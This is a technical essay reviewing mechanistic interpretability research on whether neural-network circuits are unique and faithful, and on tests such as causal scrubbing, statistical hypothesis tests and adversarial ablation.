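ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained to imitate this network normally learns the same neurons. Olah made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognises this input and produces the network's entire output for it.

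The transcoder gives the right output on that input, but through the wrong computation. Suppose the new feature adds up the first three values, subtracts 2, and sends the result to the first three outputs. For 1, 1, 1 it gives the correct output of 1, 1, 1. If the first value changes to 0, the original network's second and third outputs stay at 1, while the feature's contribution to all three falls to 0. The transcoder has memorised a case that the network computes with a general rule. According to Olah, this happens when the training data repeats an input and the training also rewards sparse activity, which favours one active feature over three. Real transcoders are trained with a similar reward.

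Olah thinks imitating a network one layer at a time limits how far a transcoder can depart from the network's computation, because it has to reproduce the real activity after every layer. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom because an early feature can contribute directly to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a small network with a known circuit. When the network computed A, used A to compute B and used B to compute C, the transcoder could replace the chain with two direct steps, from A to B and from A to C. The output was still correct, but the graph no longer showed that C depends on B. Common sparsity penalties encourage this shortcut. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

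## Whether several different circuits can each be right

Two very different circuits for the same behaviour can match the network's output equally well. The network might use both, only one, or neither. If many small circuits match equally well, that evidence doesn't justify calling any one of them "the" mechanism.

This matters in practice because removing a behaviour requires knowing whether cutting one circuit is enough, and predicting the network requires a circuit that follows the right rule. But two explanations can differ without conflicting. For example, one may name attention heads while the other lists the neurons involved. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, count explanations as conflicting only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but disagree about the steps or where they happen.

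### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough that the researchers could check nearly every circuit by running it with the rest of the network removed. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 different circuits gave the right output on every test input.

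The researchers then tried to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and a neuron's activity often fits more than one gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 readings each that were consistent with their neurons' activity, or 45,543 in total.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This gives some hope that language models have fewer readings, since they learn so many tasks. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

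The number of circuits overstates the disagreement, because two circuits that differ only by one useless connection are counted separately. Matching the output is also an easy test, since XOR has only four possible inputs apart from the noise the researchers added. Neither point explains why a single circuit has hundreds of readings.

### Two IOI circuits that share few edges

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but one can search for circuits that differ as much as possible. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this mainly with GPT-2 small. They gave every edge a switch and trained the switches together, much as Gao and colleagues did with nodes. The training rewards a circuit for doing the task, for having few edges, and for leaving the rest of the network unable to do the task. After finding one circuit $R$, they searched again with an extra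 penalty:

$$\text{overlap penalty} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} p_e$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the whole graph and $p_e$ is the probability that the new search keeps edge $e$. The sum covers only the edges in $R$, so it penalizes reusing them.

On IOI this gave two circuits, one with 1,158 edges (3.56% of the graph) and one with 1,289 (3.97%). With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges in either or both, an overlap of 4.1%. On Chen and colleagues' other grammar and code tasks, the circuits in each pair overlapped by 5% to 11% and had accuracies above 91%.

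Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance, but the two IOI circuits share twice as many edges as the roughly 46 expected for random circuits of the same sizes. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points gave circuits with an overlap of 18.5%. The circuits also share many nodes. Each uses about 70% of the nodes, and their node overlap is 64%, compared with about 54% expected by chance. So the two circuits largely connect the same nodes in different ways.

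It is less clear whether the circuits are independent mechanisms. If they were, removing one would do no harm, as with the two side-by-side copies that Wang and colleagues imagined. But when Chen and colleagues removed either of their circuits from GPT-2 small, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, so the model does not simply have a spare copy. Accuracy fell this far even though removing the smaller circuit leaves 1,193 of the larger one's 1,289 edges in place. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the rest of the network interferes with the circuit that remains.

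Chen and colleagues also repeated the search 20 times. The circuits had an average of 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6%, and only 11 edges appeared in all 20. They take this as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core. However, 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The 11 edges alone also have an accuracy of more than 90% on IOI, which suggests that a very small core exists.

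### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues then looked for the smallest subset of those 11 edges that still did the task. They found a chain of three edges that runs from the input tokens to the first MLP block, then to attention head 10.7, and then to the output. On its own, this chain gets IOI right 86.7% of the time.

Head 10.7 is surprising here because Wang and colleagues had classed it as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the right name's score. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what it does on ordinary text. When earlier parts of the network predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output. In the IOI sentence,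 the name movers predict "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and makes the right answer less likely.

The head probably works differently when the rest of the network is off. The chain enters it only through its value input, which determines what it copies. The query and key inputs, which determine where it attends, receive nothing, so it should attend about equally to every token. It would then lower the score of every word in the sentence, and lower "John" twice as much as "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. Suppose full attention to a name would lower its score by 14. With attention spread evenly over the 14 tokens, "Mary" loses 1 and "John" loses 2, so "Mary" scores higher.

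Neither team tested this explanation, but it follows from the edges in the chain and from what the head does to words it attends to. If it is right, the chain solves IOI by using a head to penalise the repeated name, although that head penalises the correct name in the intact network. Zero ablation would then have created a route to the answer that GPT-2 small does not use.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise complete network, with puzzling results.

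| Edges removed from the full network | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Cutting one edge of a chain already breaks it, so cutting another should do no further damage through that chain. The results in the table look more like those of three parallel routes, any two of which are enough. The edges do have other uses in the full network, since the first MLP block feeds many later parts and head 10.7 feeds a few. But once the head's edge to the output is cut, the head can affect the answer only through those few parts, so it is hard to see why also cutting one of its inputs would lower accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%.

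Part of the pattern could come from measuring accuracy, which depends only on which name ranks higher. If the right name leads by 3.5 and each cut reduces the lead by 2, one cut leaves it 1.5 ahead and two put it 0.5 behind. By this reasoning, a third cut should make the result worse, but it changes almost nothing. And if head 10.7 normally reduces the right name's lead, cutting its edge to the output should increase that lead.

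Chen and colleagues do not propose a mechanism to explain these numbers. They use the table to argue that no single edge is indispensable. The three edges do seem to be needed as a group, since a search barred from using any of them found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to treating IOI as one task, and the search did find good circuits when they separated the prompts by word order.

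But separating the prompts by name order makes the task much easier. The answer is always the first name in sentences like "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" and always the second in sentences like "John and Mary … John gave a drink to". A circuit for only one of these orders can choose the name by its position, without detecting which name is repeated. Its success therefore doesn't show that a circuit can perform IOI without the three edges.

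### Why some circuits must coincide

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting many matching circuits. Suppose a network has 20 edges and each adds a fixed amount to the output. There are

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

ways to choose 10 of them. If we can tell outputs apart only to 1,000 levels, at least one level must contain 185 or more of these subsets. Those circuits differ in their edges but are indistinguishable by their output. The number of subsets grows extremely fast with the number of edges, so large networks offer many more chances for such a coincidence.

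The number of possible outputs also grows fast with the number of prompts, because the circuits have to coincide on every prompt. With two prompts there are a million pairs of levels, more than the number of subsets, so a coincidence is no longer guaranteed. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head and each MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges. The circuit size that allows the most subsets allows about $6 \times 10^{45}$ of them. At 1,000 levels per prompt, that guarantees a coincidence on at most 15 prompts. Circuits may well coincide on more, but this counting argument can't prove it.

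It is harder to guarantee that two circuits with few shared edges give the same level of output. In the 20-edge example, 60,626 of the 184,756 subsets share at least six edges with any given subset (counting the subset itself). To be sure that two subsets at the same level share five or fewer edges, we need a level with more than 60,626 subsets, which is guaranteed only if we distinguish at most three levels of output.

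The theorem rests on two main assumptions:

- **Local linearity.** Each edge adds nearly the same amount to the output whichever other edges are present. This is often reasonable for small changes, but a circuit with 4% of the edges leaves out the other 96%. It also fails where one part changes its behaviour when another is missing, as backup name movers do.
- **A decision margin.** On every prompt, the full network prefers its answer by at least some amount $\gamma$, and the circuit changes each score by less than $\gamma/2$. If the right name leads by 3 and no score moves by more than 1.4, the right name still leads by at least 0.2.

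The proof relies heavily on the second assumption, that the circuits' scores are close to the full network's, which is most of what one would want to show. Counting shows only that two circuits match each other. In the 20-edge example, the 185 subsets could all be at level 400 while the full network is at level 900.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a language model has several distinct circuits for a given task, which share few edges and all match the network. They call this the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. The theorem they present as proof establishes it only where the theorem's assumptions hold. They also suggest, beyond the theorem, that behaviour emerges from many competing, partly redundant mechanisms that are active at the same time. The counting argument can't support that, because it uses nothing about what the network has learned and would apply equally well to a network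 with random weights.

### Circuits that change with the data and the settings

Even without a penalty on overlap, small changes to the search can give a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on IOI, subject-verb agreement and choosing a later year.

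To test how much the choice of prompts affects the circuit found, the researchers made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit using each. They also paraphrased prompts, added different amounts of noise to the corrupted inputs, and changed settings such as whether to combine an edge's scores by their mean or median. The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes, and no search method was consistently more stable than the others.

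Some of this instability comes from the fast approximations that researchers use to score edges. But when Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts, these effects also varied widely. A cut-off can then turn a small change in an edge's average score into a different circuit. If the cut-off is 0.100, an edge that scores 0.101 on one sample and 0.099 on the next is in the first circuit but not the second. Instability therefore doesn't show that the network has several mechanisms, but a circuit from a single run does need some measure of uncertainty, which Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting routinely.

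The order in which ACDC tests edges also affects which circuit it finds. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so there is no reason to test head 3 before head 7. Chen and colleagues shuffled this order and changed nothing else. With interchange ablation, the resulting IOI circuits shared 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in any of them (29%). With zero ablation, they shared 302 of 6,951 (4%). Much of the variation under zero ablation may therefore come from the ablation itself.

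The overlap between circuits also depends on what they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues tested Edge Pruning, another method that trains a switch for every edge. When they scored circuits only on choosing the right name, the two least similar IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.064. When the circuits had to match the full network's probabilities for every possible next token, the minimum overlap rose to 0.34. If the circuits are the same size, they share about an eighth of their edges in the first case and about half in the second. On a Python documentation completion task, the minimum overlap rose from 0.109 to 0.344.

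Chen and colleagues think the stricter target only makes the method look stable, because it retains edges that the task doesn't need. That objection is fair if the aim is to find what is enough to do IOI. But an explanation of what GPT-2 small does with the sentence has to cover its other predictions too, so a circuit that gets them wrong is inadequate. The stricter target therefore seems better for choosing between explanations of the network. Even so, the least similar circuits differ in about half their edges.

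Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, found several circuits per task under a full-distribution test in a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B. They trained a search program to propose sets of heads and MLP blocks, and rewarded each successful proposal for covering something the others in its batch did not. To test each proposal, they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its activity on another prompt. A circuit passed if the resulting predictions diverged from the full model's by less than a fifth as much as when every part was replaced. They counted only circuits that failed if any one part was removed, so none was just another circuit with a useless part added.

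Researchers found 14, 10 and 8 such circuits for three subjects from the MMLU exam questions. The 14 circuits for one subject used 189 different parts, but only seven were in all 14 circuits. For the other two subjects, 15 of 230 parts and 10 of 136 parts were in every circuit.

These circuits did much worse on new questions. On average over ten subjects, they removed only 38% of the divergence that comes from replacing every part, compared with at least 80% on the questions used to find them. Many of them may be different ways of fitting a limited set of questions rather than different ways Qwen3-1.7B answers questions on the subject. The single circuit from an ACDC-style search did slightly better on new questions, at 42%, so the poor performance is not just a result of searching for several circuits.

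### Backup parts

Circuit tracing can also find different circuits in the same network because some components change their behaviour when others are ablated, as GPT-2 small's backup name movers do. A circuit that includes the name movers and one that relies on the backups could both perform the IOI task, even if the intact network gets its answer mainly from the name movers.

*Copy Suppression* explains part of how GPT-2 small recovers from losing its name movers. The negative heads lower the score of a name that the name movers predict, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are gone. In one experiment, McDougall and colleagues found that the two main negative heads accounted for 39% of the recovery. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers are not there to copy it.

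Such compensation also occurs outside IOI. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several models and measured the effect on ordinary text. Later parts of the model often made up for some of the loss, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They estimate that perhaps 30% of the compensation comes from the final rescaling step, which also amplified weak signals in Drori's circuits. They doubt that a single mechanism explains the rest.

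Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one does, and that backup parts don't switch on at all. Instead of only removing a signal, they turned it down gradually and then reversed it. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal from the main part, with 1 for the intact network, 0 for no signal and −1 for a reversed one, a later part's contribution to the right answer is roughly

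$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

where $a$ and $\gamma$ are constants for that part. If $a = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$, the part contributes 0 in the intact network and looks idle. Remove the signal and it contributes 1, as if it had woken up. But it was responding to the main part in the same way all along.

If a part really switched on, its contribution would stay flat until the signal fell below some level, and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues tested four models on judging statements true or false, and found a reliable slope in 68 of the 81 later parts they examined. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same linear pattern, all with a negative slope.

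This is good evidence for a steady response on these tasks, though Ahmad and colleagues chose the parts for the true-or-false test by the words they promote or suppress. It doesn't rule out the messier behaviour that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text. It also weakens the distinction between active and dormant parts, because a part can contribute nothing to an answer while still responding to the main signal.

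### Redundancy or artefact

Chen and colleagues argue that backups can't explain their results, because their circuits are already active when the network runs normally. But they tested each circuit with everything else set to zero, which shows only that its edges are enough when the rest of the network is off. Those edges may not determine the answer when the whole network is running.

Real redundancy, backup parts and artefacts of the search should behave differently in the intact network. Two redundant mechanisms both push towards the right answer on ordinary prompts, and either can fail without much harm. A backup contributes little until the main part is disrupted. An artefact of the search depends on the ablation, and its edges may contribute nothing to the right answer, or work against it, once the other parts are restored. A good score for the circuit alone can hide this, as in the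 example where large contributions cancel.

The three-edge chain looks like an artefact, given what head 10.7 does in the intact network. The two larger circuits are harder to classify, since removing either one leaves the network unable to do the task. The circuits that still differ when they have to match the full distribution are the best candidates for real redundancy, but nobody has shown that each contributes to the answer in the intact network.

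*The Hydra Effect* (2023) finds that one attention layer can compensate for the loss of another, and asks which of the two is responsible for the output. If the intact network has already produced the output, the layer that contributed to it is responsible. But someone who wants to stop the network from producing that output again has to intervene on both layers.

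## Tests that ask for more than a matching output

Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network in one particular way and comparing outputs on the kind of prompt they used to find the circuit. Drori's circuits passed this test even when they followed the wrong rule. Stronger tests involve changing what replaces the switched-off parts, intervening inside the circuit, or using networks whose workings are already known.

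### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about what each part of a circuit does, as well as which parts belong to it. If a node represents only the gender of the first name, its activity on one sentence should be interchangeable with its activity on any other sentence whose first name has the same gender. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, turns this idea into a procedure. The researcher writes down what each node represents, replaces each node's activity with its activity on a random input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and checks whether the network still behaves the same way. Parts outside the hypothesis can take their activity from any input.

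This can catch errors that zero ablation misses. Suppose a network chooses between "him" and "her" by two routes. A strong route uses the first name's gender and adds 3 to the score of the pronoun it favours. A weak route uses the opposite of the second name's gender and adds 0.5. When the prompt has one male and one female name, both routes favour the right pronoun, which leads by 3.5. Under zero ablation, a circuit with only the weak route also gets every such prompt right, but with a lead of 0.5.

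Under causal scrubbing, the strong route stays on but carries the first name from a random sentence. The route therefore favours the wrong pronoun about half the time, and in those cases the right pronoun scores 2.5 lower than the wrong one. The hypothesis fails even though no prompt has two names of the same gender.

A common score is the share of performance that survives the swaps:

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

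Here $L$ is the average error, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the average error after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. If the error is 1 for the model, 1.3 for the scrubbed model and 2.5 after shuffling, the score is 80%. Because the score is based on averages, improvements on some inputs can hide damage on others.

A vague hypothesis can also score well. If no two inputs are equivalent under it, the swaps change nothing and the score is 100%. The swaps also can't reveal a part that contributes the same amount on every input, because its replacement is identical. This limitation is acceptable when explaining why the answer varies between inputs, but not when listing everything that affects the score.

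Redwood Research used the method to refine explanations of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another network checks whether brackets balance. Drori thinks such ideas are on the right track but may be too strict. One reason is that a node's activity usually varies with details that the hypothesis leaves out. If each swap preserves 97% of the performance and the losses compound, a circuit with 20 nodes keeps only 54%. The explanation could therefore be right about every node's main role and still score poorly. The method is also laborious, since someone must decide what every node represents before running it.

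### Statistical tests on published circuits

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set three criteria for an ideal circuit. It should do the task as well as the full model, removing it should remove the ability, and it should have no redundant edges. They turned these criteria into three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the reverse. A circuit fails if there is strong evidence that it wins on less than 40% or more than 60% of prompts.
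- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the network's score on a prompt should have no statistical relation to the full model's score. Any relation means that some of the relevant information is still there.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing a useless one. To estimate the effect of a useless edge, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then cut one of its new edges. A real edge should have a larger effect than 90% of these.

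They tested six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the proportion of a certain token. Both did well, as expected if the tests are sensible. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the circuit for predicting the next variable name in Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for IOI and for choosing a later year, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three tests.

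A circuit can fail the equivalence test even if it differs little from the model, because the test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scored 0.01 lower than the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 5 higher on half the prompts and 5 lower on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence for a circuit, since it means only that the data did not reveal a problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a problem.

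The minimality failures are easier to interpret, because the circuits include parts that their tasks don't seem to need. The researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the later-year circuit's, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

Shi and colleagues also found that the IOI and later-year circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of its edges. This rules out chance as the explanation, but the test is easier to pass than it seems. If a task needs 50 particular edges, a random selection of 90% of the edges includes all 50 only about 0.5% of the time, so most large random circuits are broken.

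Strangely, on IOI and the later-year task, interchange ablation of the circuit alone did more damage than interchange ablation of the whole model. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

These tests take fairly little compute because none of them requires a search over possible circuits. The largest comparison used 10,000 random edges. But they all rely on task scores, so they can show that a circuit is larger than necessary or that relevant information remains outside it, but not directly that its steps match the network's.

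### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Researchers can test a circuit's steps more directly by changing something inside the network and comparing the result with the circuit's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues did this for attribution graphs and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the predicted effects of features and the effects measured in the original model.

A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists have the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. So the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features matter more than others, but they could still be wrong about how much more. For example, if the predicted effects are 1, 2 and 3 and the measured ones are 1, 10 and 100, the rank correlation is 1.

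Ameisen and colleagues also compared how an intervention changed later activity in the model and in its transcoder-based stand-in. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. If the two changes have the same length, a similarity of 0.8 leaves an error about 63% as long as the change itself. The errors compound over later layers, so an attribution graph is more reliable for a feature's immediate effects than for a long chain of effects.

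Changing one of the three inputs in Olah's toy example would expose the memorised feature, because the change wrongly affects the outputs for the other two. But testers would find the error only if they tried that change. Each intervention takes only a few runs of the model, but there are too many combinations to try them all, and a good average result can hide a serious error on one path.

### Ablating the rest in many combinations

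Another test, proposed by a commenter on Drori's post, is to vary which parts outside the circuit are removed. A circuit that relies on cancellation usually works only when the parts that cancel each other are removed together.

Suppose the margin between two answers is the sum of three parts. Part A adds 2, part B adds 5 and part C subtracts 5. A search returns A alone as the circuit.

| Part B | Part C | Margin with A on |
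|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2 (the full network) |
| off | off | 2 (the usual test) |
| on | off | 7 |
| off | on | −3 |

If B and C didn't matter, all four margins would be the same. Choosing what to ablate at random exposes the problem half the time. An adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging choice, finds the last row, where the network gives the wrong answer. Only the circuit with all three parts passes.

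When more parts lie outside the circuit, switching off random sets of them can miss a failure that an adversary would find. If 50 of these parts each add 0.1 to the margin and another 50 each subtract 0.1, switching off a random half of the 100 typically changes the margin by about 0.5. Switching off the 50 that add to the margin lowers it by 5, which is enough to reverse an answer that leads by 4.

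Rejecting the circuit for this would be unfair if the 100 contributions are noise. In networks that compute in superposition, inactive circuits leak small signals that largely cancel, and an adversary can break a good explanation by keeping only the signals that push one way. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore make the adversary use the same choice of which signals to keep for a whole batch of inputs. If the signs of the 100 contributions vary randomly between inputs, a choice that lowers the margin by 5 on one input will typically change it by about 0.5 on another. But if B and C cancel on every input, one choice does damage on all of them, and the circuit still fails.

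The test can also miss a faulty circuit. In the pronoun example, the strong and weak routes both favour the right answer, so the weak-route circuit stays correct whatever is ablated, and only the size of the right answer's lead changes, between 0.5 and 3.5. Comparing probabilities would reveal this difference, but measuring accuracy would not. Causal scrubbing exposes the fault with either measure, because it replaces the strong route's signal with a misleading one.

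### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq and colleagues, who work mainly at Goodfire, also use the adversary to choose the units that circuits consist of. They split each weight matrix $W$ in a small language model into simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is in its input and writes that amount of the direction $u_c$ to its output. A piece can span several attention heads, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. A separate network estimates each piece's importance $g_c$ at each token, from 0 to 1. During training, the piece's strength is

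$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

where either chance or the adversary sets $r_c$ between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays on, while one with importance 0 can have any strength. Training rewards pieces that keep the model's output the same whatever the values of $r_c$, and penalises calling many pieces important. It also treats whatever the pieces fail to reproduce of the original matrix as something that the adversary can switch off.

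Restarting the adversary on every batch would take a lot of computation, so during training the researchers keep one set of adversarial values and update it a few times per batch. These values can differ between positions in the batch. For evaluation, they restart the adversary and make it use one value per piece across the whole batch.

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. It uses about 10,000 pieces in total, of which an average of 205 are important at any one token. Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for the pieces needed to predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

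| How they found the circuit | Pieces | Probability of "her" with the rest off | With random ablation | With adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without random or adversarial ablation | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| With both | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit passes even the random test and also predicts "her" after "The lady lost", but the adversary can completely destroy its prediction. A search using random ablation alone gave a 14-piece circuit, which failed just as badly against the adversary.

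The small circuit still describes a real part of the computation. Its six pieces correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two main routes in the larger circuit. One route carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other recognises a verb that a pronoun might follow. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the small circuit lacks the machinery that suppresses other predictions. It therefore leaves out most of what the prediction depends on.

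On another prompt, the adversarial test agreed with an intervention on the full model. After "<u,v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating certain pieces of the second attention layer in the full model reduced this to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from a 158-piece circuit left the probability near 1 in the usual test, where everything outside the circuit is off, so that test alone would have suggested that the pieces were unnecessary. Under adversarial ablation, removing them reduced the probability to 0.021.

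Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers search for small circuits by switching parts off without an adversary, but their evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model. The count of 150 pieces is also uncertain. With only one prompt, no other inputs stop the adversary from exploiting noise, so some of the pieces may be there only to prevent that. Some relevant pieces may also be missing, because the adversary still lowers the circuit's prediction from near certainty to 0.443.

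The decomposition as a whole is only moderately robust. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation on a batch, 3.84 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gave a divergence of about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because of the noise problem, but they have no firm rule for how much is enough.

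They want robustness partly so that explanations of single inputs can combine into an explanation of the whole network. Suppose someone invented a separate piece for every input, built to give the right output on that input alone. Each piece would pass the usual test, but together they would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. This decomposition would fail the adversarial test, because turning on the pieces for other inputs would ruin the output.

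But a robust decomposition isn't necessarily unique. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the average cosine similarity between each piece and its closest match was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. They suggest that many different decompositions may be equally faithful.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Judging by its listed dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps explain.

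### Networks with known answers

To measure how often a test accepts a false circuit, researchers need networks whose true circuits they know. Compiled transformers meet this need, but they run simple programs and weren't trained on text. Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit that matched the output of their tiny trained XOR networks. A stronger test could narrow down that list, but the list doesn't show which circuit is the true one.

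Hand-designed networks can also expose a method's flaws before anyone applies it to a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one based on Gibson's "ping pong" construction, with 64 circuits in layers of 21 neurons. The circuits form groups of eight with the same source or target neurons. Each group's weights add up to a single simple piece, so minimising only the number of important pieces does not favour separating the eight circuits. The researchers therefore penalised pieces that are important too often.

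In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) introduced a testbed closer to a real language model. They trained a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at each token, which forces each neuron to specialise. GPT-4o-mini then wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to predict where each would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

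Because the units are known, one can check whether a method recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, giving each the right number of features and the right number active at once. The transcoder reproduced the block's output with a normalised squared error of about 1%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest learned feature was only 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. So even under these favourable conditions, a nearly perfect match in output did not mean that the transcoder had found the right units.

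The testbed is less useful for judging circuits. Korznikov and colleagues know the neurons but not which of them the model relies on for a given prediction, so they still score circuits by output match and removal. They looked for circuits of up to 50 neurons on 16 prompts, leaving attention intact. On 15 of the prompts, they found a circuit that gave the expected word at least 95% of the probability the full model gave it. The median size of these circuits was 12 neurons.

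Some of these small circuits were clearly incomplete. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", a circuit of three neurons gave "mirror" 96% of its usual probability, but removing those neurons from the full model still left about 90%. Removing a circuit of 20 neurons still left 62%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways. The neurons in this model are specialised by design, so it is less likely here than in an ordinary model that the result comes from neurons being the wrong units for describing the circuit.

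### When the true circuit is large

Causal scrubbing is hard to apply to large circuits, because someone has to say what each node represents, perhaps for thousands of nodes, and small errors accumulate. The equivalence and independence tests don't need these labels, and they run the same way whether a circuit has 20 edges or 20,000.

The minimality test could mislead. If 1,000 edges each add 0.004 to a margin of 4, cutting any one of them barely changes the margin, so each may look as useless as a random edge. Removing edges in groups would better show whether they matter.

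A circuit does not have to be small to predict the effects of interventions, though a larger circuit has more combinations to test. Adversarial ablation suits large circuits especially well, because it can show that a small circuit is inadequate and lead the search to a larger one, as it did with the princess prompt. The search must also favour smaller circuits to some degree, because the whole network has nothing outside it to ablate and so always passes.

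Checking whether a test wrongly accepts small circuits requires networks whose computations are known to use many parts. The sparse transformer isn't a good choice, because at most 40 of its MLP neurons can be active at one token. A network that checks whether a string has an odd number of ones would be better. Every part matters in that computation, so any test that accepts a small circuit for it is wrong.

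## Explaining a computation that uses many parts

The network that checks for an odd number of ones has no small circuit, but it is easy to explain because its 999 parts all do the same thing. Anyone who knows what one part does and how the parts are arranged can predict the answer for any string and work out what happens if a particular part gets stuck. By contrast, the network that stores each capital in its own neuron uses only one neuron per question, but explaining it fully means listing 200 countries and their capitals.

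The number of parts a network uses on one input is therefore a poor guide to how hard the network is to explain. But these two networks are invented examples, and the parts of a language model may be much less regular.

### What an explanation has to provide

Most researchers want an explanation to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets four conditions for a mechanistic explanation, and an explanation with 10,000 parts can meet all of them. It has to be about the network and not the wider system around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, trace the causal steps from start to finish, and make predictions that could turn out to be false.

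An explanation needn't include every detail. Philosophers who study mechanistic explanation in biology and neuroscience generally ask only for the details relevant to the phenomenon, so one has to say exactly what the phenomenon is. For example, a few dozen heads may be all that is relevant to why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John", but far more may be relevant to why it gives every other word the probability it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes the related point that contrasting a network's inner mechanisms with its outward behaviour is misleading.

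Another tradition links understanding to compression. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, in which people understand something better if they can work out more about it from less memorised information. By this standard, the rule for the odd-number network is an excellent explanation and the list of capitals is a poor one.

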